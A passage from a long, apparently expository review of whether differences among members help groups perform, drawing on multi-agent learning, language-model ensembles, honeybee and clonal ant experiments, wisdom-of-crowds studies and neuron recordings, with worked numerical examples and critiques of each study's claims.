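Whether agents should behave differently depends on how the team earns its reward. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) worked out the conditions in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One rule turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and another turns the scores into the team's reward. The gain from diversity is the best reward the team can earn when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when they must all divide it the same way.

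Suppose two robots have to cover two sites. Each site's score is the effort of whichever robot contributes most there, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If both robots split their effort equally, the team scores 0.5. If each robot takes a different site, the team scores 1, a gain of 0.5. The table shows the gain for two robots and two sites under several rules, both when the robots may split their effort and when each must choose one site.

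| Score of a site | Reward of the team | Gain if robots may split their effort | Gain if each must choose one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effort | Lower site score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Largest effort | Average site score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average effort | Lower site score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Largest effort | Higher site score | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest effort | Any of these | 0 | 0 |

The general results depend on how a task's score changes when the same total effort is spread more evenly among the agents. If the score never falls, and agents can split their effort freely, diversity brings no benefit. Identical agents can match the best set of plans for unlike agents by each adopting the average of those plans. Each task still receives the same total effort, now evenly spread, so no score falls.

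Agents that differ do better than identical ones if spreading the effort always lowers the score and the team's reward rises with every task score. The exception is when the best plan for identical agents is to put all their effort into the same task. A reward that depends on the weakest task favours dividing the work, but one that depends only on the strongest does not.

Amir and colleagues tested these predictions by training agents with either separate networks or a shared one. In a game of tag with two chasers and two runaways, separate networks earned 3.47 more reward when the chasers had to catch both runaways. When one catch was enough, they earned 0.30 less, because separate networks learn more slowly. In a football drill, the reward partly depended on how well the two players covered the ball and an opponent. Separate networks earned 1.76 more when the reward required at least one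 player to attend to each, and 0.01 more when it depended on the players' average attention to both.

The theory is about differences in how agents behave, not in how they are built. In one test, agents had to spread out over several goals. Agents that shared a network headed for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks each went to a different goal. The researchers then gave the agents with the shared network sensors to detect one another. The longer the sensors' range, the smaller the advantage of separate networks, because agents with the same network could now choose different goals. Agents can therefore benefit from behaving differently without having different networks.

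### Specialisation through competition

Competition can also make agents different. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, simulated eight learners that predict quantities such as temperature, air pollution or the price of oil. Conditions switch between a few regimes, which for weather are clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme. Each learner chooses one of five prediction methods, partly at random, but favours those that have worked for it in the current regime. Only the learner with the best result in a round updates its records.

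All the learners start with blank records. A learner that happens to win in rainy weather then has a better record for rain, so it is more likely to win in rain again. Small random differences therefore grow, as they do in Kaneko and Yomo's simulated cells.

Li also keeps a set of shares for each learner, one per regime, which add up to 1. A win raises the share of the current regime. The specialisation index compares the entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, with its maximum:

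index = 1 − entropy of the shares ÷ log(number of regimes)

The index is 0 if the shares are equal and 1 if one regime has the entire share. With four regimes, a learner with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent scores 0.32, and one with shares of 92.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5 per cent scores 0.75.

Li reports an average index of 0.75 over six kinds of data and concludes that competition alone is enough to produce specialists. But those runs included a bonus that increased a learner's reward by up to 30 per cent in its favourite regime. Without the bonus, the average was 0.33, compared with 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. Competition alone therefore produced some specialisation, but more than half of the 0.75 depends on the bonus.

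The index also doesn't show whether the learners differ from one another. If all eight specialised in rain, each would score 1. On average, 87 per cent of the available methods had at least one learner that relied on them, which is better evidence of a division of labour.

These populations performed 26.5 per cent better on average than a population in which everyone always used the single best method. The gain ranged from 9.9 per cent for air quality to 41.6 per cent for cryptocurrency prices. These results again came from runs with the bonus. They show that using several methods is better than using one, but not that several learners are needed. Each learner keeps separate records for each regime, so one learner could in principle find the best method for each and switch between them. Li acknowledges that the study did not compare the populations with perfect switching or with an ensemble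 whose members do not compete.

### Mismatched codes and uneven robots

Some differences only make cooperation harder. In *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, Singh (2026) studied rings of cells that all run the same learned rule and read only their two neighbours. Each cell starts with a 1 or a 0, and all the cells have to agree on which is more common in the whole ring. Cells that also share one code usually reach the right answer. This is another case of units with the same make-up doing together what none of them can do alone, although their starting values differ.

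Singh then gave a block of 30 per cent of the cells a different code. When a cell read a neighbour from the other group, the neighbour's vote arrived reversed and its other signals arrived partly or fully shuffled. The more the signals were shuffled, the longer the ring took to agree and the less accurate it became. In rings of 20 to 120 cells, the delay grew with the size of the ring. The final votes of the two groups differed only slightly, and the groups did not split into opposing camps. The second code gave the cells no new information about the question, so it slowed them without any benefit.

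A rule trained on rings with many degrees of mismatch remained accurate at all of them, and was more accurate overall than a rule trained with a single code. Singh interprets this as robustness to a mismatch that the cells had not encountered before. That slightly overstates the result, because the training covered the whole range of mismatch and used the same shuffle as the tests.

Real robots differ from one another even when their builders don't want them to. Raoufi, Romanczuk and Hamann (2023), in *Individuality in Swarm Robots with the Case Study of Kilobots*, measured small, cheap robots made for swarm research. When meant to drive straight, each robot consistently veered in its own direction. Calibration reduced the veering only temporarily, and one robot that at first drove almost straight was curving left after a few runs.

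The researchers then had the robots search for a light. Each robot drove forward while its light reading improved and turned when it didn't. When the program always turned right, robots that veered left did worse than the others, and some drove out of the area. But in some cases, uncalibrated robots found the light better than the calibrated "ideal" one. Raoufi and colleagues tested the robots one at a time, so their experiments show that a flaw can help a robot, but not that a mixed swarm would do better than a uniform one.

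*Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines* comes closer to testing a group. Hein and Bongard (2026) simulated 100 small machines made of springs, each with a different shape, and trained each to move to the right. They then joined the machines in pairs, either two copies of one machine or two different machines, and trained only the connector between them, which held some pairs loosely and others tightly. Finally, they tested the pairs in 12 environments not used in training, including ice, sand, wind and steps.

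Single machines travelled almost four body lengths on flat ground but just over two in the new environments. Loosely joined pairs of different machines performed best on average, and tightly joined pairs did poorly. Connectors trained on pairs of different machines worked almost as well on pairs of identical machines, but connectors trained on identical pairs could not take advantage of differences between machines.

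Hein and Bongard found that the connectors changed the weaker machine's movement more than the stronger one's, and that training on unlike pairs strengthened this effect. The advantage of a mixed pair was therefore not simply a greater chance of including a machine that suited the new ground. The loose coupling mattered as much as the difference between the machines.

### The maximum heterogeneity model

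Artis and colleagues model agents covering a demand on a circle of operations and conclude that any such system becomes more heterogeneous as it improves. This claim is much broader than these experiments support.

Much of this conclusion follows from how they set up the model. All agents have the same total amount of skill, so an agent can be very good at a few operations or fairly good at many, but cannot have two separate peaks. The system also pays a penalty at every operation where its output falls short:

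penalty = (demand − output) ÷ output

If the demand for an operation is 4, an output of 2 gives a penalty of 1, an output of 1 gives 3, and an output of 0.1 gives 39. The penalty is therefore extremely large when part of the demand is almost uncovered, but there is no penalty for producing too much. If the demand has several separate peaks, agents with one peak each have to spread out. The researchers tested demands with one to eight peaks, and heterogeneity in large systems closely followed how varied the demand was (correlation 0.90).

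The model gives different results under other assumptions. Identical generalists are enough if demand is the same for every operation, and identical specialists are the best match if demand has one narrow peak. Artis and colleagues acknowledge both cases but set them aside as extreme. Identical agents also do well when resources are plentiful, because they can overproduce in some places to produce enough in others. Agents that can't communicate all become the same kind of generalist, since each has to try to meet the whole demand alone. The model therefore supports the best-result reading for groups with limited skills, scarce resources, varied demand and good communication, but not as a rule for every system of agents.

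One of their comparisons also favours the unlike agents. Unlike agents came close to the best possible result in groups of about four, while identical agents needed about eleven. Demand in this test peaked at two points on opposite sides of the circle. A strong penalty held the unlike agents near the peaks and the identical agents near the point midway between them, where demand was lowest. The identical agents therefore did badly partly because of where the researchers had put them.

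A test with changing demand gave a more balanced result. It compared two identical agents with two unlike ones. Demand began exactly where the identical pair was most skilled, then drifted at random. During the drift, the identical pair produced about four times as much on average, but the unlike pair's output was steadier, with 41 per cent less relative variation.

The paper's three authors all work at Callosum, a computing company in London. The paper uses the model to argue that large AI systems should run on a mixture of different chips, whereas most of the work today runs on one type. This conclusion is convenient for the company, which is a good reason to look closely at the model's assumptions, though it is not evidence that the model is wrong.

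### Ensembles and teams of language models

An ensemble is a set of models that answer the same question and pool their answers, for example by voting. Li notes that builders traditionally make the members differ by starting them from different random weights, training them on different samples of the data, or training each one on the mistakes of the earlier ones. All of these methods work with models of the same design.

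As with averaged guesses, voting helps less when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If the models all fail on the same questions, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. Either way, a single model that is right 80 per cent of the time does better. Adding a weaker model to a team can therefore hurt more than its different errors help.

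A single language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it normally chooses each word partly at random. A team can therefore consist of several models or of several answers from one model. Junlin Wang and colleagues (2024) argued for mixing different models in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. In their system, several models each draft an answer, other models read all the drafts and improve on them, and a last model writes the final version. A mixture of freely downloadable models scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a system's answers to those of a reference model. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57.5 per cent.

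That result doesn't show whether the gain came from having different models or from having several drafts. Wenzhe Li, Yong Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* with Self-MoA, a version that takes all the drafts from the single best model. Self-MoA beat the mixture by 6.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, and by an average of 3.8 per cent on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning about code. They attribute this to a trade-off in which weaker models make the drafts more varied but worse on average. Mixing is more promising when the models are about equally good and have different strengths.

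This is strong evidence that a team of language models doesn't need different models, although the drafts still have to differ. If the best model wrote the same draft six times, the last model would have no more to work with than if it had received one. The best model may also be the most expensive, so a fair test would give both teams the same budget. A mixture of cheaper models might then produce more drafts.

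Models from different companies may also be less different than they seem. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues introduced the term "Artificial Hivemind" for the tendency of language models to give a narrow range of similar answers. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this tendency further in *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*. They collected 50 answers to each of 15 open-ended questions from each of four models, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Even between different models, the similarity was often above 0.75, where 1 is the maximum. They attribute this to shared training data and similar methods of training models to give answers that people approve of.

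Different models that give similar answers to open-ended questions may be less able to correct one another, but this similarity doesn't prove that they make the same mistakes. Open-ended questions usually have no single right answer, so researchers have to measure correlated errors on questions that do.

Tu and colleagues also tried to make a single model's answers more varied. Their system, PRISM, picks three random nouns, searches the web for each, extracts ideas from the results and links them to the question. The model then receives this network of ideas along with the question. Without PRISM, the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a similarity of 0.78 to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.68 to Qwen3-4B's own answers with PRISM. Giving the model different material therefore changed its answers more than switching to another company's model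 did.

On a separate test, GPT-4o-mini gave an average of 2.65 distinct answers on its own and 3.41 with PRISM. On a test of rare diseases, PRISM found correct diagnoses that the plain models missed, so at least some of the extra variety was useful. But PRISM also needs web searches and several more steps for every answer, and the comparison with plain models doesn't control for this.

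## Experiments with groups of animals and people

Researchers can control how much members differ more tightly in insect colonies than in other living groups. They can choose how many fathers a honeybee colony has, and one species of ant produces workers that are almost perfect genetic copies of one another.

### Honeybee colonies with one father or many

A honeybee queen typically mates with 6 to 20 males and stores their sperm, so the workers in her colony are all her daughters but have many different fathers. Workers with the same father share about three quarters of their genes on average, and those with different fathers share about a quarter. A researcher can therefore make a colony much more uniform by inseminating the queen with sperm from a single male. The workers still differ somewhat, because each egg receives a different half of the queen's genes.

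Jones, Myerscough and colleagues (2004) used this method in *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* to study how bees control the temperature around their developing young. The best temperature is about 35 °C. Bees cool the nest by fanning their wings and evaporating water, and warm it by huddling together and working their flight muscles.

*Genetische diversiteit belangrijk voor stabiele temperatuur van broednest* (2005), a Dutch beekeeping magazine's account of the work, gives the measurements. The researchers compared four single-father colonies with four whose queens had mated naturally, giving all of them equal numbers of workers and amounts of brood. Over four weeks, both kinds of colony averaged 35 °C, but the temperature ranged from 33.8 to 36.2 °C in the single-father colonies and from 34.6 to 35.4 °C in the others. When the researchers heated the surrounding air to 40 °C for an hour,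 the fluctuations in the single-father colonies were almost four times as large.

Four colonies of each kind is a small sample, and only the queens of the single-father colonies had been artificially inseminated. A further test avoided this problem by comparing bees within each of two colonies whose queens had received sperm from five drones. The researchers warmed the air step by step from 25 to 40 °C, caught bees that were fanning at the entrance, and identified their fathers from their DNA. In one colony, the daughters of two drones hardly fanned, while those of two others were very active. In the second colony, the fathers' shares of the fanning bees were more even but still differed. A bee's father therefore influences how readily it fans, although the bees missing from the entrance may have been cooling the nest elsewhere.

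### Response thresholds

Biologists usually explain these results with response thresholds, meaning how strong a stimulus has to be before an animal starts a task. Suppose a colony has 1,000 bees, all with a threshold of 36 °C for fanning. At 35.9 °C no bees fan, and at 36.1 °C they all do, so the nest cools too far, all the bees stop and it warms up again. If the thresholds are instead spread evenly between 35 and 37 °C, 250 bees fan at 35.5 °C and 500 at 36 °C, so cooling increases gradually with temperature. Graham, Myerscough and Jones simulated colonies in which thresholds differed between father lines, and got patterns very similar to those in the hives (*Modelling the role of intracolonial genetic diversity on regulation of brood temperature*).

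Identical bees could also respond gradually if each of them reacted partly by chance. In the model that Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) use in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, an animal with threshold θ that meets a stimulus of strength s starts work with probability

P = s^η / (s^η + θ^η)

where η sets how sharply it reacts. With θ = 10 and η = 2, the probability is 0.2 at a stimulus of 5, 0.5 at 10 and 0.8 at 20. A thousand identical bees would then send about 200, 500 and 800 workers, a smooth response without any differences among them. With η = 20, the probability jumps from 0.11 at a stimulus of 9 to 0.87 at 11, and identical bees would overreact. Differences in threshold therefore matter most when each individual reacts sharply.

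### Growth and survival of new colonies

Mattila and Seeley compared the growth of honeybee colonies whose workers had one father with that of colonies whose workers had many. When a honeybee colony swarms, the queen leaves with several thousand workers to found a new nest. They have to build comb, collect food and raise young before winter, and only about 20 per cent of new colonies around Ithaca, New York, survive that long. According to *Genetic diversity in honeybee colonies boosts productivity* (2007), a Cornell University press release, 12 queens received sperm from 15 drones each and nine from a single drone. Each queen set off in June with almost 8,000 workers, according to Yong's *Genetic diversity gives honeybees an edge*.

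Mattila and Seeley (2007), in *Genetic Diversity May Be the Key to New Honey Bee Colony Success*, report that after two weeks many-father colonies had built 30 per cent more comb, stored 39 per cent more food and foraged 27 to 78 per cent more than single-father colonies. By the end of summer they had five times as many bees. They gained most during short periods when nectar was plentiful. Their workers also performed more waggle dances, which direct nestmates to food, so some of the benefit of diversity may have come from better sharing of information.

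All nine single-father colonies had starved by December, while three of the 12 many-father colonies lived through their first year. The number of colonies alive in spring is weak evidence on its own, because if three of the 21 had survived by chance, all three would have been many-father colonies about one time in six. But according to Yong, all the many-father colonies were still alive after the autumn cold that helped to kill the single-father colonies, which is very unlikely to be chance.

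These experiments removed diversity from a species that evolved with it, so they may overstate how much insect societies in general need it. As Mattila and Seeley point out, the queens of most social insects mate with only one or two males, and their colonies function. In honeybees, though, the benefit continues beyond the usual number of mates. For *Honey Bee Colonies Headed by Hyperpolyandrous Queens Have Improved Brood Rearing Efficiency* (2015), Delaplane, Pietravalle and colleagues inseminated queens with sperm from 15, 30 or 60 drones. The colonies with 30 or 60 fathers raised more brood per bee and had fewer samples with parasitic mites than those with 15. Resistance to parasites can make a diverse colony more successful without making it better at solving problems.

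### Ants that clone themselves

Clonal raider ants have no queens. Every worker lays eggs that develop into near-perfect genetic copies of herself, and every worker can do every task. In *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour at the onset of group living* (2018), Ulrich, Saragosti and colleagues used this species to test whether nearly identical animals divide up work. They filmed 112 colonies of one to 16 ants for about 40 days (Inside Science, *Ant Experiment May Show the Origins of the Insects’ Teamwork*, 2018). The ants in each colony had the same genotype and age, and paint marks let a computer follow each one.

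In colonies of as few as six ants, some mostly stayed with the young while others mostly went out to forage or dispose of waste. Specialisation increased with colony size. Ants in larger colonies also lived longer and had more offspring, and the offspring grew faster.

The experiment varied the number of ants in each colony, not how much they differed, and in Ulrich and colleagues' model most of the improved stability in larger colonies comes from size itself. For example, larger colonies almost never left their young unattended (Ulrich, Kronauer and Tokita, 2019, *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants*). If each ant were at the nest half of the time, independently of the others, two ants would leave it empty a quarter of the time, six ants about 1.6 per cent of the time, and 16 ants practically never. The ants have to be in different places at any given moment for this to work, but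 they don't need to differ in any lasting way. Daniel Kronauer, the senior researcher, says in Rockefeller University's *Ant-y social* that "you don't need specialization to see an effect", though specialisation makes the effect stronger.

The reason the ants specialised is less clear. The research team expected to need a model in which ants influence one another, but a standard threshold model without social influence reproduced the results. That model assumes small, fixed differences between individuals. Suppose one ant starts feeding the larvae when their hunger signal reaches 10, and another when it reaches 11. If both reliably respond at these levels and not before, the first ant always feeds the larvae before the signal reaches 11, so a 10 per cent difference in threshold leaves it doing all the feeding. Near-identical ants can therefore specialise, but the experiment does not show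 whether identical ones would.

An earlier experiment with the same species suggests that ants can come to differ through experience alone. Ravary, Lecoutey and colleagues (2007), in *Individual experience alone can generate lasting division of labor in ants*, controlled whether individual ants found prey when they went out. After a month, ants that had always found prey were still foraging, whereas those that had never found any had turned to caring for the brood. In nature, luck in finding prey could be enough to produce the same pattern.

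Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, also found that some ants specialise in fighting. Three times, they put a dead ant of another species into each of 36 colonies of four or eight raider ants. In one trial, one raider ant met the dead ant 14 times without trying to sting it, while another tried in 13 of 18 encounters. The same ants tended to be aggressive in successive trials, particularly in the larger colonies.

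Scores also varied more within the larger colonies. To check that this wasn't an effect of having more ants to measure, Li and colleagues repeatedly picked four ants at random from each colony of eight. The average standard deviation of these samples' scores was between 0.92 and 1.17 in 95 per cent of the repetitions, but it was only 0.82 in the real colonies of four. Being in a larger group therefore seems to increase the differences between ants. Li and colleagues regard the origin of these differences as an open question, but they suggest that tiny variations in temperature or food during development may start them, and that experience and social contact then amplify them.

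In the 2021 study, Ulrich and colleagues compared colonies of one type of ant with half-and-half mixtures of two types. They used 120 colonies of eight or 16 workers and tracked how far each ant ranged from the nest.

| Types in the mixture | Difference in behaviour between the types, compared with separate colonies | Division of labour, compared with separate colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Two clonal lines | Smaller | Not consistently greater |
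| One-month-old and three-month-old ants | About the same | Greater |
| Regular workers and larger ants with more egg-producing tubes | Larger | Greater |

A model in which types differ only in their thresholds predicts that mixing always increases the division of labour, but mixing the two clonal lines did not. The researchers reproduced all three patterns once they let the types differ in efficiency as well. In this version of the model, efficient workers in a mixed colony spend more time on a task to make up for inefficient nestmates, which can make the two types behave more alike. The experiment measured where the ants went, so it is evidence about specialisation but not about how well the colonies performed.

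### Choosing a nest

Thresholds can also help a group choose between options. Suppose each ant accepts a nest site if the site's quality exceeds the ant's threshold, and otherwise rejects it. Two sites have qualities of 60 and 70, and the colony takes the one that more ants accept.

| Thresholds of the ants | Accept the site of quality 60 | Accept the site of quality 70 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
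| All 65 | 0% | 100% | Better site wins |
| All 50 | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| All 80 | 0% | 0% | Tie |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 60% | 70% | Better site wins |

Identical ants can choose the better of two sites if their shared threshold falls between the sites' qualities. Otherwise the sites tie, and a colony that breaks the tie at random will pick the worse one half of the time. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* shows in simulations that uniform thresholds are enough when the quality of the options is predictable, but that varied thresholds are important when it isn't. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* applies the same idea to *Myrmica* ants.

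In this example, larger groups benefit more from varied thresholds. The better site wins if at least one ant has a threshold between 60 and 70. With random thresholds, that happens 65 per cent of the time for ten ants and 99.5 per cent for fifty.

Nicolis and Deneubourg (2022) reach a different conclusion about group size, using a model in which members attract one another. Groups of unlike members made decisions more efficiently in most cases, especially when the groups were small. Identical members who strongly follow one another tend to switch all at once when their number or the conditions pass a critical point. They may then stay where they are even after conditions change back, which is called hysteresis. Differences among members made both sudden switching and hysteresis less likely. When members reinforced one another very strongly, the number of stable arrangements of the group grew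 very rapidly. Because the model is deliberately minimal, it shows that differences can have these effects, but not how large the effects are in any real species.

An experiment with Argentine ants found no such benefit from mixing. Colonies choosing a nest usually have to trade speed against accuracy, because gathering information takes time. Hui and Pinter-Wollman (2014) compared groups in which all, half or none of the ants were exploratory. Exploratory ants made the choice faster and more accurate, but their effects were additive, so mixing the two kinds gave no extra advantage.

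### Galton's ox and guessing twice

People differ in far more ways than ants and can't be bred for experiments, so researchers have mostly varied what people know and whether they influence one another.

Francis Galton's *Vox Populi* (1907) describes the best-known example of an accurate crowd. At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence to guess the weight of an ox after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton analysed 787 legible tickets. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198, an error of less than 1 per cent. Half of the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, so a typical competitor was wrong by about 37 pounds, about four times the median's error. Galton later reported the mean, which was off by one pound.

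Galton's crowd included butchers and farmers as well as people who knew little about cattle, and they guessed separately. He didn't vary any of these conditions, so his result can't show whether different kinds of people, different information or independence made the crowd accurate.

In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) tested the closest human counterpart to a crowd of copies, one person guessing twice. They asked 428 people eight questions about world facts, then asked each person to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. Second guesses helped less because people repeat most of their own errors.

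### Influence that narrows opinions

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, varied how independently people made their estimates. In Zurich, 144 students in groups of 12 answered six questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and estimated each answer five times. Between rounds they learned the group's average, every member's estimate, or nothing about the others' estimates. They earned money for accuracy.

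When the students could see other estimates, their own moved closer together and their confidence increased, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Anyone who asked such a group for advice would find close agreement, but the true value would more often lie at the edge of the range of estimates or outside it.

Simon Farrell (2011) reanalysed the data and found that influence had improved the individual students' estimates, even though it made the group less diverse. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the spread of guesses falls while the crowd's error stays the same, the members' average error must fall.

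Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the crowd can also improve. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, they recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. Each person gave an estimate, then revised it twice. In some groups, each member saw the estimates of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections. In other groups, everyone saw the estimate of one central person. People in the control groups saw no one else's estimates.

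The average estimate became more accurate in the groups with equal connections, even though the estimates became less diverse. This happened because people whose first guess was more accurate tended to change it less. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 90, 100 and 140, an average of 110. If all three move halfway towards the average of the other two, their guesses become 105, 107.5 and 117.5, and the average is still 110. But if the person who guessed 100 doesn't move, the average falls to 107.5.

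In the groups with a central person, the others moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was good. The group's average improved only if the central person's estimate was on the same side of the average as the true answer. Becker and colleagues varied who could see whose estimates, not how different the members were. Their results show that losing diversity does no harm as long as the better-informed members keep their influence.

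### Making a crowd wrong in opposite directions

In *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Balenzuela and colleagues (2024) pushed people's estimates apart instead of letting them converge. Before answering, half of the people considered a very low number and the other half a very high one. Such numbers, called anchors, pull people's estimates towards them. Across four experiments with 1,362 adults, the average estimate was more accurate with this method than without it, both for estimating quantities and for forecasting.

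The method can work even if it makes people less accurate on average. Suppose the true value is 100 and everyone guesses 60, so the squared error of the crowd's average guess is 1,600. A low anchor lowers half of the guesses to 40, and a high anchor raises the other half to 140. The average individual squared error rises to 2,600, but the crowd's average is now 90 and its squared error only 100. The high anchor has a larger effect than the low one here, as one might expect when guesses can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. If the crowd's average had already been right, the same shifts would have made it worse.

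The experiments varied the information people received, and participants were put in the low or high group regardless of who they were. The results are therefore good evidence that differences of opinion can help a crowd, but no evidence that one needs different kinds of people.

### The collective intelligence factor

Averaging guesses needs no cooperation, but *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) is about groups that work together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number, general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups have something similar by giving 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation.

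Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first study, with 40 groups of three, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next one for 18 per cent. A group's score on this factor also predicted how well it played draughts against a computer. The factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of the members (0.15) and the intelligence of the smartest member (0.19). Scores on it were higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the emotion test.

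These results are correlations, because the researchers let the make-up of the groups vary by chance instead of making some more diverse than others. The result for women is also about their share of the group, not whether it mixed men and women.

Bates and Gupta (2017) dispute the claim that individual ability matters little. In *Smart groups of smart people*, they report three studies with 312 people in which the members' IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Neither the number of women nor equal turn-taking had the expected effect. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from this line of research and argued that the data don't support a general factor of collective intelligence.

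Measurement error can explain part of the disagreement, because noisy tests make correlations look weaker than they are. But explaining 80 per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89. For noise alone to reduce that to 0.15, both tests would need a reliability of about 0.17, where 1 means no noise. That is implausibly low, so the tasks or the participants probably differed as well.

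Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, for *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*. They found a general factor that predicted performance on further tasks, and concluded that how members collaborate matters more for this factor than their individual skill. The size of the dataset makes it the best evidence for the factor, but it does not settle the dispute. Woolley and Thomas Malone worked on both the 2010 study and this analysis, so it is not an independent test. Good collaboration may also partly reflect members' ability, and the two are hard to separate without assigning people to groups by ability.

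Neither side of this dispute shows that groups need members who differ from one another. Equally able people with similar minds could score highly if individual ability explains the factor, and they could still collaborate well if collaboration explains it.

### Moderate differences in thinking style

In *The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams*, Aggarwal, Woolley and colleagues (2019) directly studied differences among the members of 98 teams. They measured each member's cognitive style, which is how a person prefers to take in and organise information. Some people think mainly in words, some in detailed pictures, and others in spatial diagrams. The researchers also gave each team a set of collective intelligence tasks.

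Teams with a moderate mixture of styles scored higher than teams whose members were very similar or very different. A plausible explanation is that similar members bring too few approaches to a problem, while very different ones struggle to understand one another.

The teams then played ten rounds of a game in which each member chose a level of effort without talking to the others, and the lowest choice limited what everyone could earn. To do well, they had to learn to expect the same effort from one another. Teams with higher collective intelligence learned faster, so the researchers concluded that a moderate mixture of styles helps learning indirectly.

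Unlike the experiments with estimates, this study concerns kinds of member, so it bears more directly on the best-result reading. But the researchers measured each team's diversity and did not vary it independently of the members' other characteristics. A curve that rises and then falls also depends heavily on the teams at its two ends, and with 98 teams there may be few of them. Teams of very similar people did worse only in comparison with other teams, and even their members differed in many other ways.

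## Recordings from brains and brain tissue

Researchers can choose who joins a discussion group or which ants share a nest, but not which neurons make up a living brain. Neuroscientists instead measure how much neurons differ, then calculate or simulate how those differences affect a network.

### How much neurons differ

The usual method is patch clamping. The researcher presses the tip of a very fine glass pipette against a neuron in a slice of living brain tissue, then injects current into the cell and records its voltage. One useful measurement is the distance to threshold, the gap between the neuron's resting voltage and the voltage at which it fires. Another is the pattern of spikes that a steady current produces. *Simple models of quantitative firing phenotypes in hippocampal neurons* divides neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, into those that only fire continuously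 and those that fire in bursts or stutter.

Many neurons fire more slowly as a steady current continues, and the strength of this slowing can differ greatly between types. *Evolving Simple Models of Diverse Intrinsic Dynamics in Hippocampal Neuron Types* puts it at about 0.2 for one hippocampal type and 0.02 for another at the same current.

Neurons of the same type differ too. Rich, Moradi Chameh and colleagues (2022), in *Loss of neuronal heterogeneity in epileptogenic human tissue impairs network resilience*, recorded 77 neurons of one type from the human temporal lobe. Their distance to threshold averaged 21.2 millivolts with a standard deviation of 7.8, so about two thirds of them lay between 13 and 29. An input that makes one of these neurons fire may leave another far from firing.

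### Why correlated firing limits a population

Averaging noisy neurons does not remove the errors the neurons share, just as averaging a crowd's guesses does not remove the crowd's shared errors. Suppose a hundred neurons each signal the brightness of a light by how fast they fire, with equally large random errors. If the errors of any two neurons have a correlation of 0.1, the average of all hundred is only about as accurate as the average of nine independent neurons.

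Shared errors do less harm if the neurons respond to the light in opposite ways. Suppose neuron A fires one unit more when the light comes on and neuron B fires one unit less, and their errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Subtracting B from A gives a signal of 2 with an error variance of 1, because the shared part of their errors cancels. If both neurons fired one unit more, adding them would also give a signal of 2, but with an error variance of 3.

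*High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* models two pools of neurons, where all neurons in a pool have the same firing rate and the same correlations. When the researchers varied these values randomly across neurons, the error rate fell in every draw.

Neurons can also be redundant because they respond to the same features of a stimulus at the same moments. A second neuron then mostly repeats the first one's information and helps only by averaging out some of the noise.

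### Mitral cells in the olfactory bulb

Mitral cells carry signals about smells from the olfactory bulb to the rest of the brain. In mice, about 25 of them share the input from one cluster of sensory nerve endings, called a glomerulus, so they seem especially likely to send the same signals. Padmanabhan and Urban (2010) used drugs to block the connections between cells in slices of mouse olfactory bulb, then injected the same rapidly fluctuating current into 15 mitral cells, 30 to 40 times each. In a 2014 follow-up, they studied how one kind of ion channel contributes to the differences among mitral cells.

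Each cell responded in much the same way every time, but different cells responded differently. A computer program using only the spikes could identify which cell had produced them 86 per cent of the time. However, the cells looked less independent when Padmanabhan and Urban compared spikes less precisely in time. The average correlation between all the responses was 0.08 when they compared spikes to the nearest millisecond, but 0.34 when they used windows of 16 milliseconds.

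They then assembled groups of responses on a computer, taking several responses from one cell for a uniform group and responses from different cells for a mixed group. The table shows how much information about the current each group carried in 8 milliseconds.

| Cells in the group | Uniform group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 10 | 1.27 bits | 2.66 bits |

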